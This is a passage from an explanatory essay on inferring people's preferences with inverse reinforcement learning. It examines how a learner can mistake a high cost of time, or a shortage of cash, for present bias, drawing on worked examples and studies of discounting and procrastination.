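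They conclude that designers should probably stop assuming that people are rational, which is reasonable advice for the cases they studied. But in most of their experiments, the learner has the correct model of the person's bias. When they test wrong models, the learner either takes a biased person to be rational or gets the person's bias slightly wrong. They don't focus on the opposite mistake, attributing a bias to someone who doesn't have it. They also find that a rough model of short-sightedness can be good enough, but this finding applies to people who really are short-sighted. It gives little reason to expect that such a model would work for someone who is responding to the cost of time.

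### Copying a person and helping one

How much the errors matter depends on what the inferred rewards are for. Rawat and Rust recall that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the modern form of IRL in 2000, wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to give an artificial agent a reward function that would let it perform well at a task.

A program that only has to imitate the freelancer in the busy season can succeed even if the rewards it infers are wrong. It infers a reward for the quick job that is nearly as high as the reward for the big one, so it books quick jobs, as he would, and comparing its choices with his would show no errors.

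People usually infer rewards because they want to use them in new situations. Hong and colleagues point out that someone who only wanted to reproduce the behaviour could copy it directly. They also warn that some environments greatly amplify small errors in a reward function, so no one can guarantee that an inferred reward function will perform well without knowing where the system will use it.

Suppose a new tool would let the freelancer finish big jobs in one hour instead of three. In the busy season, he would then earn £190 every two hours, raising his rate from £50 an hour to £95. The learner, however, infers that the big job is worth at most £61.22 to him. It would estimate that the tool raises the job's discounted value from £59.40 to £60.61, and would recommend paying at most £1.21 per job for it.

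## Why does a fitted model report a bias that is not there?

When designers fix the discount factor in advance, the learner's mistakes appear in the rewards it infers. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions the alternative of fitting the discount rate to the person's behaviour. In a Bayesian version, the learner starts with a prior, which gives each candidate explanation a probability, and updates those probabilities as it observes choices. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) describes an early method of this kind, with a joint prior over what a person values and how they act.

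Fitting works well if one of the candidate explanations is right. If none is, the learner still divides all its probability among them, and it can become very confident in whichever one fits best.

### Doughnuts on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues built a learner that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. The learner observes someone walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. One branch is near the starting point, and the other is beside the shortest route to the café.

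The person follows the Boltzmann model, except that they weight a utility d steps away by 1/(1+kd). Each restaurant provides one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the person can enjoy a doughnut and regret it soon afterwards. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 8 and then −4, and a meal at the café is worth 3 and then 6. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is four steps away and the café is seven. With these weights, the doughnut is worth 8/5 − 4/6 = 0.93 and the café is worth 3/8 + 6/9 = 1.04, so the person heads for the café. At the door of the second doughnut shop, with the café still two steps away, the doughnut is worth 8 − 4/2 = 6 and the café is worth 3/3 + 6/4 = 2.5, so the person goes in.

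Evans and colleagues call the person who takes this path Alice. She is naive in the same sense as the person who buys a gym membership and then goes home. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the second doughnut shop.

The learner describes a person by five things:

- what she believes about the restaurants, such as which ones are open
- her utilities
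- her type, meaning whether she discounts at all and, if so, whether she foresees her own changes of mind
- k
- α, which measures how reliably she chooses

For each combination of these, the learner calculates the probability that the person would take the observed path and multiplies it by the combination's prior probability. It then scales the results to add up to 1. This gives a joint posterior, which is the probability of each complete description of the person. Evans and colleagues used priors in which all values within fixed limits are equally likely.

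If the two doughnut shops are equally good, Alice's path is inefficient whatever her preferences, because someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop. The learner infers that she either chooses very carelessly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, because she set off for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

Beth's path alone can't determine k and the café's utility separately, because a higher utility can be offset by a higher k. If she valued the café only a little, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop. If she valued it very highly and k were low, she could have taken the direct route without giving in, so she would have had no reason to take the detour.

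Evans and colleagues then gave the learner three walks by the same person. She ended up at a doughnut shop on two of them, and on the other she took Beth's detour and ended up at the café. A learner that doesn't allow for inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts, and must treat the detour as noise. The full model gives a probability of only 0.59 that she prefers the café, and that figure depends on the prior. If the prior makes careless choices less likely, the probability rises, because the other explanations for her behaviour become more likely.

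### What the human judges tested

Evans and colleagues could not check these answers against the truth, because Alice and Beth are only paths on a diagram. They instead tested whether people would draw the same conclusions, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, then rated explanations for Alice's or Beth's path. The highest-rated explanation was that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier walks. They suggested a false belief, such as Alice not knowing about the nearer shop, or a simple preference more often than temptation, and the model also ranked these explanations higher. In the third, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54 percent of their answers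 favoured the café.

This last result is hard to distinguish from a coin toss because the margin of error was 7 points, though Evans and colleagues describe it as a majority agreeing with the model. The first two experiments are better evidence that the model's inferences are somewhat like a person's. They don't show that either the model or the judges are right about what someone wants, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for future work.

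People can also overlook the same things a model leaves out. Suppose Alice's office had called while she was walking and cut her lunch break short. She would have had a good reason to stop at the second doughnut shop, but none of the learner's five quantities represents how much time she has or what else she could do with it, so the learner would still infer that she was careless or naive.

### Inferring the discount function from a switch

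Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat the rewards as known and infer the discount function from the moments when a person switches from one activity to another. The old activity must be worth more to the person just before a switch, and the new one just after it, so the two are equal at the switch. Their method searches for the discount function that brings the two values as close as possible at all the observed switches.

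Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems. In one, a person decides from moment to moment whether to spend income or invest it. Everything might end at any time, with the kind of unknown risk that Tannira and Bettencourt describe, so the person spends at first and switches to investing once the risk seems low. Given switching times with some random error, the method found best-fitting discount functions that were close to the true one.

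This was a fairly easy test, because the method was given the rewards, and the true discount function belonged to the family it was fitting. Schultheis and colleagues planned to apply the method to human experiments next.

The simulated investor has a hyperbolic discount function but, like the freelancer, no present bias. Her choices always match a plan she could have made at the start.

### Twenty choices by the freelancer

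Suppose we fit a model to the freelancer's choices in the busy season. We give it the fees and how long he has to wait for them, but not what his other work pays. It can use either exponential or hyperbolic discounting to explain his choices.

He prefers £60 after one hour to £150 after three when there is no wait before the jobs. A hyperbolic discounter would choose this way only if 60/(1+k) were more than 150/(1+3k), which requires k to be above 3 per hour. With k at 3, £150 due in a day would be worth about £2 to him now. An exponential discounter would need a γ below 0.63 per hour, which would make the £150 worth about a quarter of a penny.

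Both figures are absurd for someone who happily waits a month for an invoice to be paid, but the learner has only observed his choices between jobs. It now observes 10 choices made without the half-hour wait and 10 made when every job begins with one. He always takes the quick job in the first set and the big job in the second, which maximises his reward rate in both cases.

With the wait, the fees arrive after 1.5 and 3.5 hours. A hyperbolic discounter would then prefer the big job whatever k is, so any k above 3 explains all 20 choices. An exponential discounter's preference depends only on the two-hour difference between the jobs, which hasn't changed, so no single γ can explain both sets of choices. The best-fitting γ makes him indifferent between the jobs throughout.

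To compare the models, suppose that under each model he chooses the option he prefers with probability 0.9, or each option with probability 0.5 if he is indifferent. The table adds a third model, in which he maximises his reward rate.

| Model | Probability of each choice | Probability of all 20 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting | 0.5 | About 1 in a million |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k above 3 | 0.9 | About 1 in 8 |
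| Maximising reward rate | 0.9 | About 1 in 8 |

Each choice favours the hyperbola over the exponential by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Over 20 choices, the factor is 1.8^20, or about 127,000 to 1. Even a learner that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 for exponential discounting would end with odds of about 127 to 1 for the hyperbola. After 20 more such choices, the evidence from all 40 would favour the hyperbola by about 16 billion to 1.

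These odds show only that the hyperbola fits much better than the exponential. They are evidence of present bias only if one of those two models must be right. The learner's confidence came from having so few models to compare. If the designers add the third model with the same prior probability as the hyperbola, the odds between the third model and the hyperbola end up about even, because both predict the same 20 choices.

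Checking the winning model's fit wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the hyperbola predicts every choice correctly. Only different data, such as choices from the slack season, could reveal it.

An estimate based on switching points looks even more precise. The freelancer switches to big jobs once the wait before every job exceeds 13 minutes and 20 seconds. At that point, the fees arrive after 1.222 and 3.222 hours, and setting 60/(1+1.222k) equal to 150/(1+3.222k) gives a k of 9 per hour, which fits perfectly even though he doesn't discount at all.

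If the learner isn't given the values he places on the jobs, it has to infer them too, with the same trade-off as for Beth. A k of 1 per hour fits all 20 choices if he values the big job between 1.8 and 2 times as much as the quick one. With a k of 3, the range is 2.1 to 2.5, and with a k of 10, it's 2.25 to 2.8. The true ratio is 2.5, so the learner can infer less impatience only by underestimating how much he values the big job. The range also widens as k rises, so a learner that initially assigns equal probability to all ratios will lean towards steep discounting.

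### When money is short

A shortage of money can mislead a learner much as a high cost of time can. Someone with an overdue electricity bill may have a good reason to prefer $100 today to $110 next month, but a discount function can't represent the bill.

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, studied this with Americans whose household income was $40,000 a year or less. They randomly assigned people to take an online survey shortly before or shortly after payday. In the part that measured patience, the typical person in the before-payday group had 31 percent less in the bank.

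About a thousand people, some before payday and some after, divided $500 between an earlier cheque and a later one that earned interest. The earlier cheque went out either the same day or four weeks later. Present-biased people should put more into the earlier cheque when it goes out the same day. The after-payday group put about $5 less into it in that case, so it showed no sign of present bias. The before-payday group put more into it, and the difference between the two groups' changes was $10.60.

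The same people also chose between a shorter survey due soon and a 30-minute survey due a month later. Both groups were more eager to postpone the work when the first deadline was 5 days away than when it was 90 days away, which suggests real present bias about effort. But this tendency was no stronger before payday. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that being short of cash, not weaker self-control, probably explains the difference in the money choices. People without a credit card showed the payday effect clearly. The effect was half as large and not statistically significant among people with a card, but the difference between cardholders and non-cardholders was not significant either.

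The measured effect is only about 2 percent of the $500, but the true effect may be somewhat larger, because around 30 percent of the before-payday group started the survey after they had been paid.

In *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, Dean and Sautmann (2020) explain more generally why choices about money may reveal little about patience. Suppose two people each earn 3 units this week and 3 next week, and can save or borrow without interest. The satisfaction each gets from an extra unit is 1 divided by the amount they are already spending that week. The patient one gives both weeks equal weight and spends 3 in each. The impatient one gives next week half as much weight as this week, and so spends 4 this week and 2 next week.

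Each of them can now receive a small extra payment either this week or next. To the patient person, it is worth 1/3 per unit in either week. To the impatient person, it is worth 1/4 per unit this week. Next week it would be worth 1/2, but they discount that by half, which also gives 1/4. Neither cares when the payment arrives, although one is twice as impatient as the other. The impatient person's impatience has already led them to spend more this week, which makes extra money this week less valuable.

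If borrowing becomes more expensive as people get deeper into debt, their choices will also change with their finances. Dean and Sautmann tested this with 1,013 poor households in Bamako, Mali. In three consecutive weeks, the household heads chose between various sums paid immediately and 300 West African francs (about 60 US cents) paid a week later. They also made the same choices with both payments delayed by another week.

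On average, people wanted well over four francs next week for each franc today. That figure rose by about 0.3 in weeks when a household had an unexpected expense such as an illness or a theft. It fell by about 0.4 for every extra $100 of income from sources largely outside the household's control, such as formal transfers. Households spent an average of under $6 a week on these unexpected expenses, so a fairly ordinary misfortune could make a household look noticeably less patient for a week.

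In the first week, about 15 percent of the people who answered consistently were less patient when one of the payments was immediate, the usual sign of present bias, but another 15 percent were more patient. Dean and Sautmann warn that a single reversal may just reflect a change in someone's finances. Averages can be more informative. In their model, if people are less patient on average when one payment is immediate, at least some of them must be present-biased. But present bias can exist without this pattern, so its absence in Mali doesn't show that the households were time-consistent.

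### Present bias that a shortage doesn't explain

In *How soon is now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) found present bias that is much harder to explain away. They asked 494 adults from two poor neighbourhoods of Nairobi to make 48 choices each about how to divide 400 or 600 shillings between two dates. They then paid out one of each person's choices, picked at random, through M-Pesa, a mobile money service that the participants already used. The typical total payment was more than four times a participant's daily spending.

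In some sessions, same-day payments arrived by the time people left the laboratory. In others, they arrived by six in the evening, at least four hours after a morning session. The researchers estimated β, the extra factor applied to everything that isn't immediate, for each type of session.

| Same-day payment | Share given to the earlier date if it was today | Share if it was weeks away | Estimated β |
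|---|---|---|---|
| As people left | 47.7% | 44.9% | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| By six in the evening | 43.6% | 42.9% | 0.98 to 0.99 |

A delay of a few hours was therefore enough to remove nearly all the bias. The cost of time can't explain this result, because receiving a payment by phone doesn't keep people from doing anything else. A shortage of money probably doesn't explain it either. Few people's finances change between lunchtime and evening, and participants with at least 1,000 shillings in the bank were no less present-biased than the others. Participants also didn't move payments towards days when they expected to be short of cash. Distrust isn't a good explanation either, because 98 percent of participants expected both payments to arrive on time.

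In the American study, Carvalho and colleagues sent their cheques by post, so even the "immediate" money took at least a day to arrive. If present bias about money disappears within hours, this delay helps explain why the after-payday group showed none. The results from Mali fit this explanation less well, because people there got their immediate payments on the spot and still showed no present bias on average. However, the payments were tiny, and changes in the households' finances could have hidden a modest bias.

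The freelancer's fitted k also implies a much stronger bias than the estimates from Nairobi. A β of 0.9 takes about 10 percent off a delayed payment, on top of ordinary discounting, while a k of 3 per hour would take nearly 99 percent off a payment due tomorrow. Money in a laboratory may be less tempting than a doughnut, and individual estimates in Nairobi varied widely, but a gap this large should make a designer doubt the fitted value.

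### Leaving out a bias that is real

Designers could stop the learner from misdiagnosing the freelancer by removing hyperbolic discounting from the list of candidates, but the learner would misread people like Alice, or the smoker who wishes to quit. Evans and colleagues built their model to prevent this second mistake.

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) shows how this can hurt the person. In its model, a fast, automatic system values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0. A slower, deliberate system cares about the person's diet and values the doughnut at −1 and the smoothie at 1. The slower system makes the choice, but overruling the fast one takes effort equal to ψ times the reward that the fast system gives up.

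Suppose ψ is 3. If both snacks are available immediately, the smoothie is worth 1 − 3 = −2 after subtracting the effort, so the person takes the doughnut, which is worth −1. Suppose instead that the person orders today for tomorrow, and that the fast system discounts tomorrow's rewards by half and the slow one by a tenth. The doughnut is then worth −0.9 and the smoothie 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, so the person orders the smoothie.

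A learner that assumes the person is rational, and observes only what happens at the table, infers that the person likes doughnuts. An automated assistant run by this learner might keep the kitchen stocked with them, leaving the person at −1 every day. An assistant that accounted for the conflict would keep doughnuts out of the kitchen. The person would then drink the smoothie without any effort, which is worth 1. This conclusion depends on treating the slower system's goals as the person's real ones, an assumption Peysakhovich states.

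## Which observations can separate present bias from a high cost of time?

Including both present bias and the cost of time in a model helps only if the two predict different choices in the situations the learner observes, and in some of the most natural situations they predict the same choices.

### Leaving things until the deadline

Someone who puts off a task until the last moment may be present-biased, but waiting can also make sense if their free time varies from day to day. Researchers have used such delays as evidence of present bias. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) describes one study that classified people as procrastinators if they chose their health plan close to the deadline.

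Suppose a woman has to fill in a form on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. It takes an hour, which costs her more when she is busy. Each day, the cost is equally likely to be £20, £60, £80 or £120, and she finds out which that morning. If she leaves the form until Wednesday, she has to do it whatever the cost, which is £70 on average. So on Tuesday she should do it if the cost is £20 or £60. On Monday, the expected cost of waiting is £55, because she will do the form on Tuesday if the cost is £20 or £60 and otherwise face an average of £70 on Wednesday. So she does it on Monday only if the cost is £20. Her chance of doing the form, if she hasn't done it already, rises from 25 percent on Monday to 50 percent on Tuesday and 100 percent on Wednesday. It rises even though she has no present bias, because she has fewer days left on which the cost might be lower.

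A second woman does have present bias. She gives later costs only 70 percent of their weight, and doesn't foresee that she will do the same tomorrow. Her hour is equally likely to cost £20, £40, £80 or £140, so it also averages £70. On Tuesday, waiting seems to cost her 0.7 × £70, or £49, so she does the form if her hour costs £20 or £40. On Monday, she expects waiting to cost £50, which seems like £35, so she does the form only if her hour costs £20. If she hasn't already done the form, her chances of doing it on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are 25, 50 and 100 percent, the same as the first woman's. An observer who knew only when each woman finished couldn't tell which one was biased, even after many weeks.

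Heidhues and Strack prove that this problem is general. They assume that the payoff from doing the task varies at random, with the same distribution in every period, and that the observer knows the exact chance of completion in each period. The chance of completion then never falls as the deadline approaches, whether or not the person is biased. Conversely, any discount factor below 1, combined with any degree of present bias, can produce any such pattern, given a suitable distribution of payoffs. The proof covers people who foresee their bias perfectly and people who don't foresee it at all.

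Knowing a little about the payoffs isn't enough to identify present bias. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a person with no present bias has five periods to do a task. The analyst knows the average and spread of the payoffs but has to guess the shape of their distribution. Four common guesses give estimates of the present-bias parameter β between 0.56 and 0.82, when the true value is 1. The guess that fits best gives 0.82, with errors so small that the analyst would have no reason to suspect it. In a similar example with a true β of 0.9, observing more periods eventually moves the estimates further from the true value.

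Observing behavior under several deadlines doesn't help much either. *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting* (Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider, 2023) considers tasks like paying a New York parking ticket, where the penalty rises in steps. In its examples, someone with a β of 0.8 is less likely to pay on any given day than an unbiased person with the same costs, but a modest change in the assumed costs makes the two patterns almost identical. With enough data, an analyst could still tell them apart, but only by assuming a specific shape for the distribution of costs.

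Heidhues and Strack stress that present bias may still be a major reason why people finish late. They show that it would help to ask people, at each stage, what they would pay to keep the chance to do the task later. As the days run out, that chance loses value faster for someone who is waiting for a quiet day than for someone who is just putting off the effort. But in the five-period example, the answers would fit any β from 0.82 to 1.28, even if the analyst knew the ordinary discount factor δ. With 20 periods, they would determine β quite precisely, though only if δ were known.

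### Changing a plan

One way to look for present bias is to ask people to choose in advance and later let them change their minds. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20 percent chose one on the day.

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people without any present bias could produce these figures. Suppose that on the day, one person in five has eaten too much and prefers the healthy snack by 5 units, while everyone else prefers the unhealthy one by 1. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, because a 20 percent chance of gaining 5 outweighs an 80 percent chance of losing 1. If 38 percent of people don't know in advance how they will feel and the rest do, 50 percent choose the healthy snack in advance and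 20 percent choose it on the day, and everyone who switches goes from healthy to unhealthy.

The hunger example shows why choices that consistently change in the same direction don't prove time inconsistency, although most people probably don't know a week ahead how hungry they will be. People often learn how much their time is worth between making a plan and acting on it. For example, a man who plans to spend Saturday on his tax return may get an offer of well-paid work on Friday.

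Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem covers choices along a single scale, such as how much of a job to do today, where a person has one favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it. If the person's full advance ranking is known, their later choices refute time consistency only if they rank one option above another in advance but always reverse that ranking later. For someone who planned to do half the job today, this would mean doing less than half on every occasion. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of revised choices that found this.

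The size of the bias is just as hard to estimate. In one of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, people plan to split work equally between two days, but on the first day they choose to do only 45 percent of it on average. Strack and Taubinsky fit these figures perfectly under 14 combinations of assumptions about what people learn and how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant. The resulting values of β range from 0.15, an extreme present bias, to 8.17, an even more extreme bias towards the future.

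Changes in circumstances also seem to matter in practice. Strack and Taubinsky cite an experiment in which the same people had two chances to revise their food choices. The correlation between switching to unhealthier food on the first occasion and doing so on the second was only 0.2 to 0.33, so lasting differences between people explained 4 to 11 percent of the variation.

### The same question a month later

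Many experimenters predict whether people will change their minds instead of waiting to see. They ask someone to choose between $100 today and a larger sum next week, and then between the same sums in four and five weeks. If the person is more patient about the distant pair, they infer that the person would abandon a patient plan when the time came. This assumes that the person would give the same answer about today and next week if asked again a month later.

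In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) tested this assumption with students at the University of British Columbia. The students answered both questions, and four weeks later they chose again between an immediate payment and one a week away. Halevy calls a person's preferences stationary if they are equally patient about the near and distant pairs when asked about both on the same day. Such a person shows no sign of present bias in a standard experiment.

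Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 61 made a different choice from the one they had made in advance, but 25 of these had stationary preferences. If differences of up to a dollar don't count as changes, 47 students changed their choice, and 24 of them had stationary preferences. In a second experiment with 59 students, the share of those who changed their choice but had stationary preferences was somewhat lower, at 35 to 38 percent. A standard experiment would therefore have missed many of the students who changed their minds. It would also have wrongly counted some students as changing their minds because they were more patient about the distant pair, even though they kept to their plans.

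Halevy suggests that a shortage of cash explains some of the changes. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment in at least one of the lists with $100 at stake, and only four of them were equally patient on both dates.

The freelancer would also look time-inconsistent by this standard. In either season, adding the same delay before both jobs doesn't change his choice, so his preferences are stationary. But if he said in the slack season which job he would take in a month, and the busy season then arrived unexpectedly, he would change his answer.

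### Asking for a price

Strack and Taubinsky show that revised choices become much more informative if people also put a price on their options. The price has to be in something whose value to them doesn't change in the meantime, such as a small sum of money paid much later. If a person is time-consistent, the price they give in advance should equal the average of the prices they give later.

In one version of the snack experiment, someone would give up $1 in advance to get the healthy snack. On the day, they have a 20 percent chance of valuing the healthy snack $5 more than the unhealthy one and an 80 percent chance of valuing it $1 less. On average they value it only $0.20 more, which is less than the $1 they would give up in advance, so hunger alone can't explain the change.

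This method would also distinguish the two women with the form. Suppose we ask each of them on Sunday what payment, due next month, she would want for filling in one more form on Tuesday. Both the work and the money are in the future, so both women ask for £70. On Tuesday, the unbiased woman asks for £20, £60, £80 or £120, depending on how busy she is, which still averages £70. For the biased woman, the work is now immediate, but she still gives the money only 70 percent of its weight. She therefore asks for her cost divided by 0.7, or £100 on average. If either woman's time were worth twice as much, all her prices would double, but the ratio of her average Tuesday price to her Sunday price would stay the same.

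Strack and Taubinsky think that an experiment by Augenblick and Rabin comes close to meeting the necessary conditions. It measured how much work people were willing to do for various sums of money paid later. The method fails if a person's need for money changes between the two decision dates, for example because of an unexpected bill. It also can't distinguish present bias from a mistaken forecast. Someone who always underestimates how busy they'll be next week will also ask for too little money when deciding in advance.

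### Changing the cost of time

Another approach is to change what a person's time is worth, or whether a delay uses it up, and see whether the choices change as they would if the person were responding to the cost of time. Suppose the freelancer has a colleague who gets the same offers but discounts hyperbolically, with a k of 4 per hour, and considers only the next payment. In the busy season, £60 after one hour is worth 60/5, or £12, to him, and £150 after three hours is worth 150/13, or about £11.54, so he takes the quick job, as the freelancer does. The table shows what each does if one thing changes.

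| Change to the busy season | Freelancer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Other work pays £20 an hour, not £40 | Big job | Quick job |
| Other work between jobs lasts eight hours, not one | Big job | Quick job |
| Every job begins with a half-hour wait | Big job | Big job |
| Both jobs begin with a half-hour wait, but only today | Quick job | Big job |
| The only job on offer pays £110 for three hours | Declines | Accepts |
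| Software does the job while he works on something else | Big job | Quick job |
| Both fees double, but only today | Big job | Quick job |

Cutting the pay for other work doesn't change the colleague's choice, because the colleague's discount function contains only the fees and the delays. In real life, a slack season may also leave someone short of cash, which would make the quick job more attractive. A switch to the big job is therefore fairly strong evidence that the person is responding to the cost of time, but a failure to switch is harder to interpret.

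**Time between offers.** If other work lasts eight hours, quick jobs bring the freelancer £42.22 an hour overall and big jobs £42.73, so he should switch. He might not notice such a small difference, so a good experiment would use offers that are further apart. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in which people chose between 4 cents immediately and 10 cents after 15 seconds. Only one person chose the 10 cents at all, and only a third of the time. For a second group, a 15-second delay followed the smaller reward, so taking it no longer saved any time. Everyone in this group took the 10 cents on most trials. A discount function could explain this only if the second group happened to be far more patient.

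Carter and colleagues found a weaker effect of the same kind in experiments with students. In one comparison, the students chose between 25 cents after 5 seconds and 50 cents after a minute. A hyperbolic discounter with k below 0.02 per second should take the 50 cents, whatever the gap between trials. But in the second experiment, the estimated odds of choosing the 50 cents were 2.8 to 1 with a 90-second gap and only 1.3 to 1 with a 30-second gap. With the shorter gap, the 25 cents gave the higher reward rate, so the students shifted in the right direction but still chose the 50 cents too often to maximise that rate. Carter and colleagues suggest that some students may have realised that the session would end after a fixed number of trials. Choosing the smaller reward would then have saved time but not earned more money.

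Comparing one-off and recurring delays is especially useful because a one-off delay changes the choice of someone who discounts but not the choice of someone who values his time. The freelancer, who values his time, ignores a half-hour wait that happens only today. The colleague, who discounts, switches to the big job, now worth £10 to him against £8.57, whether or not the wait will happen again. The experimenter has to make clear whether the wait will recur, since the freelancer should switch if he expects it to.

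Offered a single three-hour job for £110, the freelancer declines because he could earn £120 from other work in that time. The colleague, who discounts steeply, values £110 after three hours at £8.46 and £40 after one hour of other work at £8. He accepts the job because he ignores what he could earn in the remaining two hours. A steep discounter can therefore seem impatient when choosing between two jobs but too willing to accept a long job offered on its own. For someone who values time correctly, the same hourly earnings should explain both decisions.

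Carter and colleagues compared two-way choices with stay-or-leave decisions. In the stay-or-leave version, students always received the first 25 cents, then either waited for another 25 or started a new trial. When the larger reward's advantage grew by a cent per minute, the odds of choosing it rose by about 6 percent in the two-way version and about 10 percent in the stay-or-leave version. This may be because leaving explicitly starts the next trial, which reminds people that they are making a series of choices. But steep discounting can also produce a difference between the versions, because someone who leaves has to wait through the gap before getting another reward. Comparing the versions can therefore separate the two explanations only at delays for which their predictions differ.

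When software does the job, people are free during the delay, and only the freelancer switches to the big job. The payments still arrive at the same times, so the colleague doesn't change his choice. Paglieri (2013), in *The costs of delay. Waiting vs. postponing in intertemporal choice*, distinguishes waiting from postponing and argues that their different costs explain why people seem much more patient in some tasks than in others.

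Boredom complicates this comparison. Xu, Vincent and Gonzalez-Vallejo point out in *Waiting in inter-temporal choice tasks affects discounting and subjective time perception* that waiting may be unpleasant even when it is short. People who become more patient when they can leave the room may just be less bored. An experimenter could check this by giving people something entertaining to do that earns them nothing, then varying how much they could earn by doing something else.

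**Larger rewards.** If both fees double for one day, the big job pays £180 more for two extra hours, so the freelancer, whose time is worth £50 an hour, takes it. The colleague's choice depends only on the ratio of the fees, so he still takes the quick job. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because people often seem more patient about larger sums even when waiting takes up none of their time. A better test would also double the pay for other work and make both changes permanent. The freelancer should then go back to quick jobs, but someone who is simply more patient about large sums should not.

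### Ten choices from the slack season

In the previous section, a hyperbola and a model that maximises reward rate explained the freelancer's 20 busy-season choices equally well. Now suppose the learner also sees him choose 10 times in the slack season, with no wait before the jobs, and he takes the big job every time.

The rate model predicts all 30 choices correctly. If we again assume that he takes the option a model favours with probability 0.9, the probability of all 30 choices under this model is 0.9^30.

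The hyperbola cannot explain all 30 choices with one value of k. In the 10 busy-season choices without a wait, he took the quick job, which requires a k above 3 per hour. In the 10 slack-season choices, he was offered the same two jobs and took the big one, which requires a k below 3. The best compromise is a k of 3, which makes him indifferent between the jobs and gives each of these 20 choices a probability of 0.5. The hyperbola still predicts each of the other 10 choices, made when every job began with a half-hour wait, with probability 0.9, so the probability of all 30 is 0.5^20 × 0.9^10.

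The rate model is therefore favored by a factor of (0.9/0.5)^20, or about 127,000 to 1. Ten choices in new circumstances were enough to distinguish the models, while further choices in the busy season would not have favored either one, however many were observed.

The hyperbolic model can also fit all 30 choices if it has a separate k for each season, which would mean that he is more patient in the slack season. But it doesn't predict whether his patience will rise or fall in new circumstances, so the fit is weaker evidence for it. If it treats values of k above and below 3 as equally likely in any new circumstances, it has a 50 percent chance of being right about what he prefers, while the rate model makes a definite prediction. Observing him at a new level of pay for his other work would then favour the rate model by a factor of about 2, provided he behaves as it predicts. Ten new levels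 would favour it by about 1,000 to 1. More choices at the same level would add almost nothing, so it is better to observe him in many different circumstances than many times in a few.

### When someone has both

These odds show that a hyperbola with a fixed k models the freelancer poorly, but they don't rule out bias. Suppose he responds to the cost of time but also prefers early payment, so that he values the big job's £150 at 5 percent less, or £142.50. He would still make the same 30 choices.

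The bias would show up if his other work paid £25 an hour. Without the bias, he would take the big job, which brings him £43.75 an hour overall against £42.50 for the quick one. With it, the big job seems to bring in only about £41.88 an hour, so he takes the quick one. He switches to big jobs when his other work pays less than £22.50 an hour, rather than less than £30 as he would without the bias. Switching at all shows that he responds to the cost of time, and the hourly pay at which he switches shows whether anything else affects his choice.

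We can't tell from the switching point what that other influence is. He would also switch at £22.50 if he had no bias but disliked the big job enough to want an extra £7.50 for it, or if he counted each hour between jobs as 40 minutes, as in the Malapportionment Hypothesis. To tell these explanations apart, we could have his clients pay him for everything at the end of the month, so that neither job brought the money sooner. We could then ask him for the lowest fee he would accept for the three-hour job if it were the only one on offer in the busy season.

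| Reason for switching at £22.50 | Switching point with monthly pay | Lowest fee with monthly pay |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers early payment | £30 | £120 |
| He dislikes the big job | £22.50 | £127.50 |
| He underestimates the time between jobs | £22.50 | £120 |

When someone has both present bias and a high cost of time, the other comparisons measure different things. Adding a one-off wait before both jobs doesn't affect the choice of someone who considers only the value of his time, so if the wait makes a person switch jobs, the switch must come from the way he discounts. Comparing prices given in advance with prices given on the day measures present bias about effort, even if the person's time is very valuable. Letting someone work during a delay removes the income lost by waiting, but any remaining impatience may still be partly due to fear that the money won't arrive or a need for cash.

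Present bias can be hard to separate from ordinary discounting even when the cost of time is known. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2019) studies people who foresee their own bias. It compares situations that differ in their future consequences but not in their immediate payoffs. In theory, enough of these comparisons can narrow β and δ down to a few possible pairs of values. In practice, the product βδ is much easier to estimate than either number alone. For example, a β of 0.9 with a δ of 0.8 gives next period's rewards a weight of 0.72, and so does a β of 0.8 with a δ of 0.9. The two pairs give different weights to rewards two periods away, 0.576 and 0.648, but people's choices are noisy, so a learner needs a lot of data to detect such differences. A learner could therefore predict fairly well how much someone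 will give up today for tomorrow without knowing how much of that person's impatience is present bias.

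## What happens when a system corrects a bias the person does not have?

Suppose the freelancer signs up with a booking assistant designed to protect users from their own impatience. The assistant has observed him taking quick jobs in the busy season and has fitted a hyperbola with a k above 3 per hour. It now has to decide which job is better for him. Economists often answer such questions by removing the present bias and keeping the person's other preferences. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls this the long-run criterion and notes that it is common but somewhat controversial.

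Without discounting, the big job is worth £150 and the quick one £60, so the assistant concludes that he loses £90 every time he takes a quick job. But once his other work is counted, he would lose £10 every time he took a big one. The long-run criterion would give the right answer if the assistant applied it to all his future work rather than to one job at a time.

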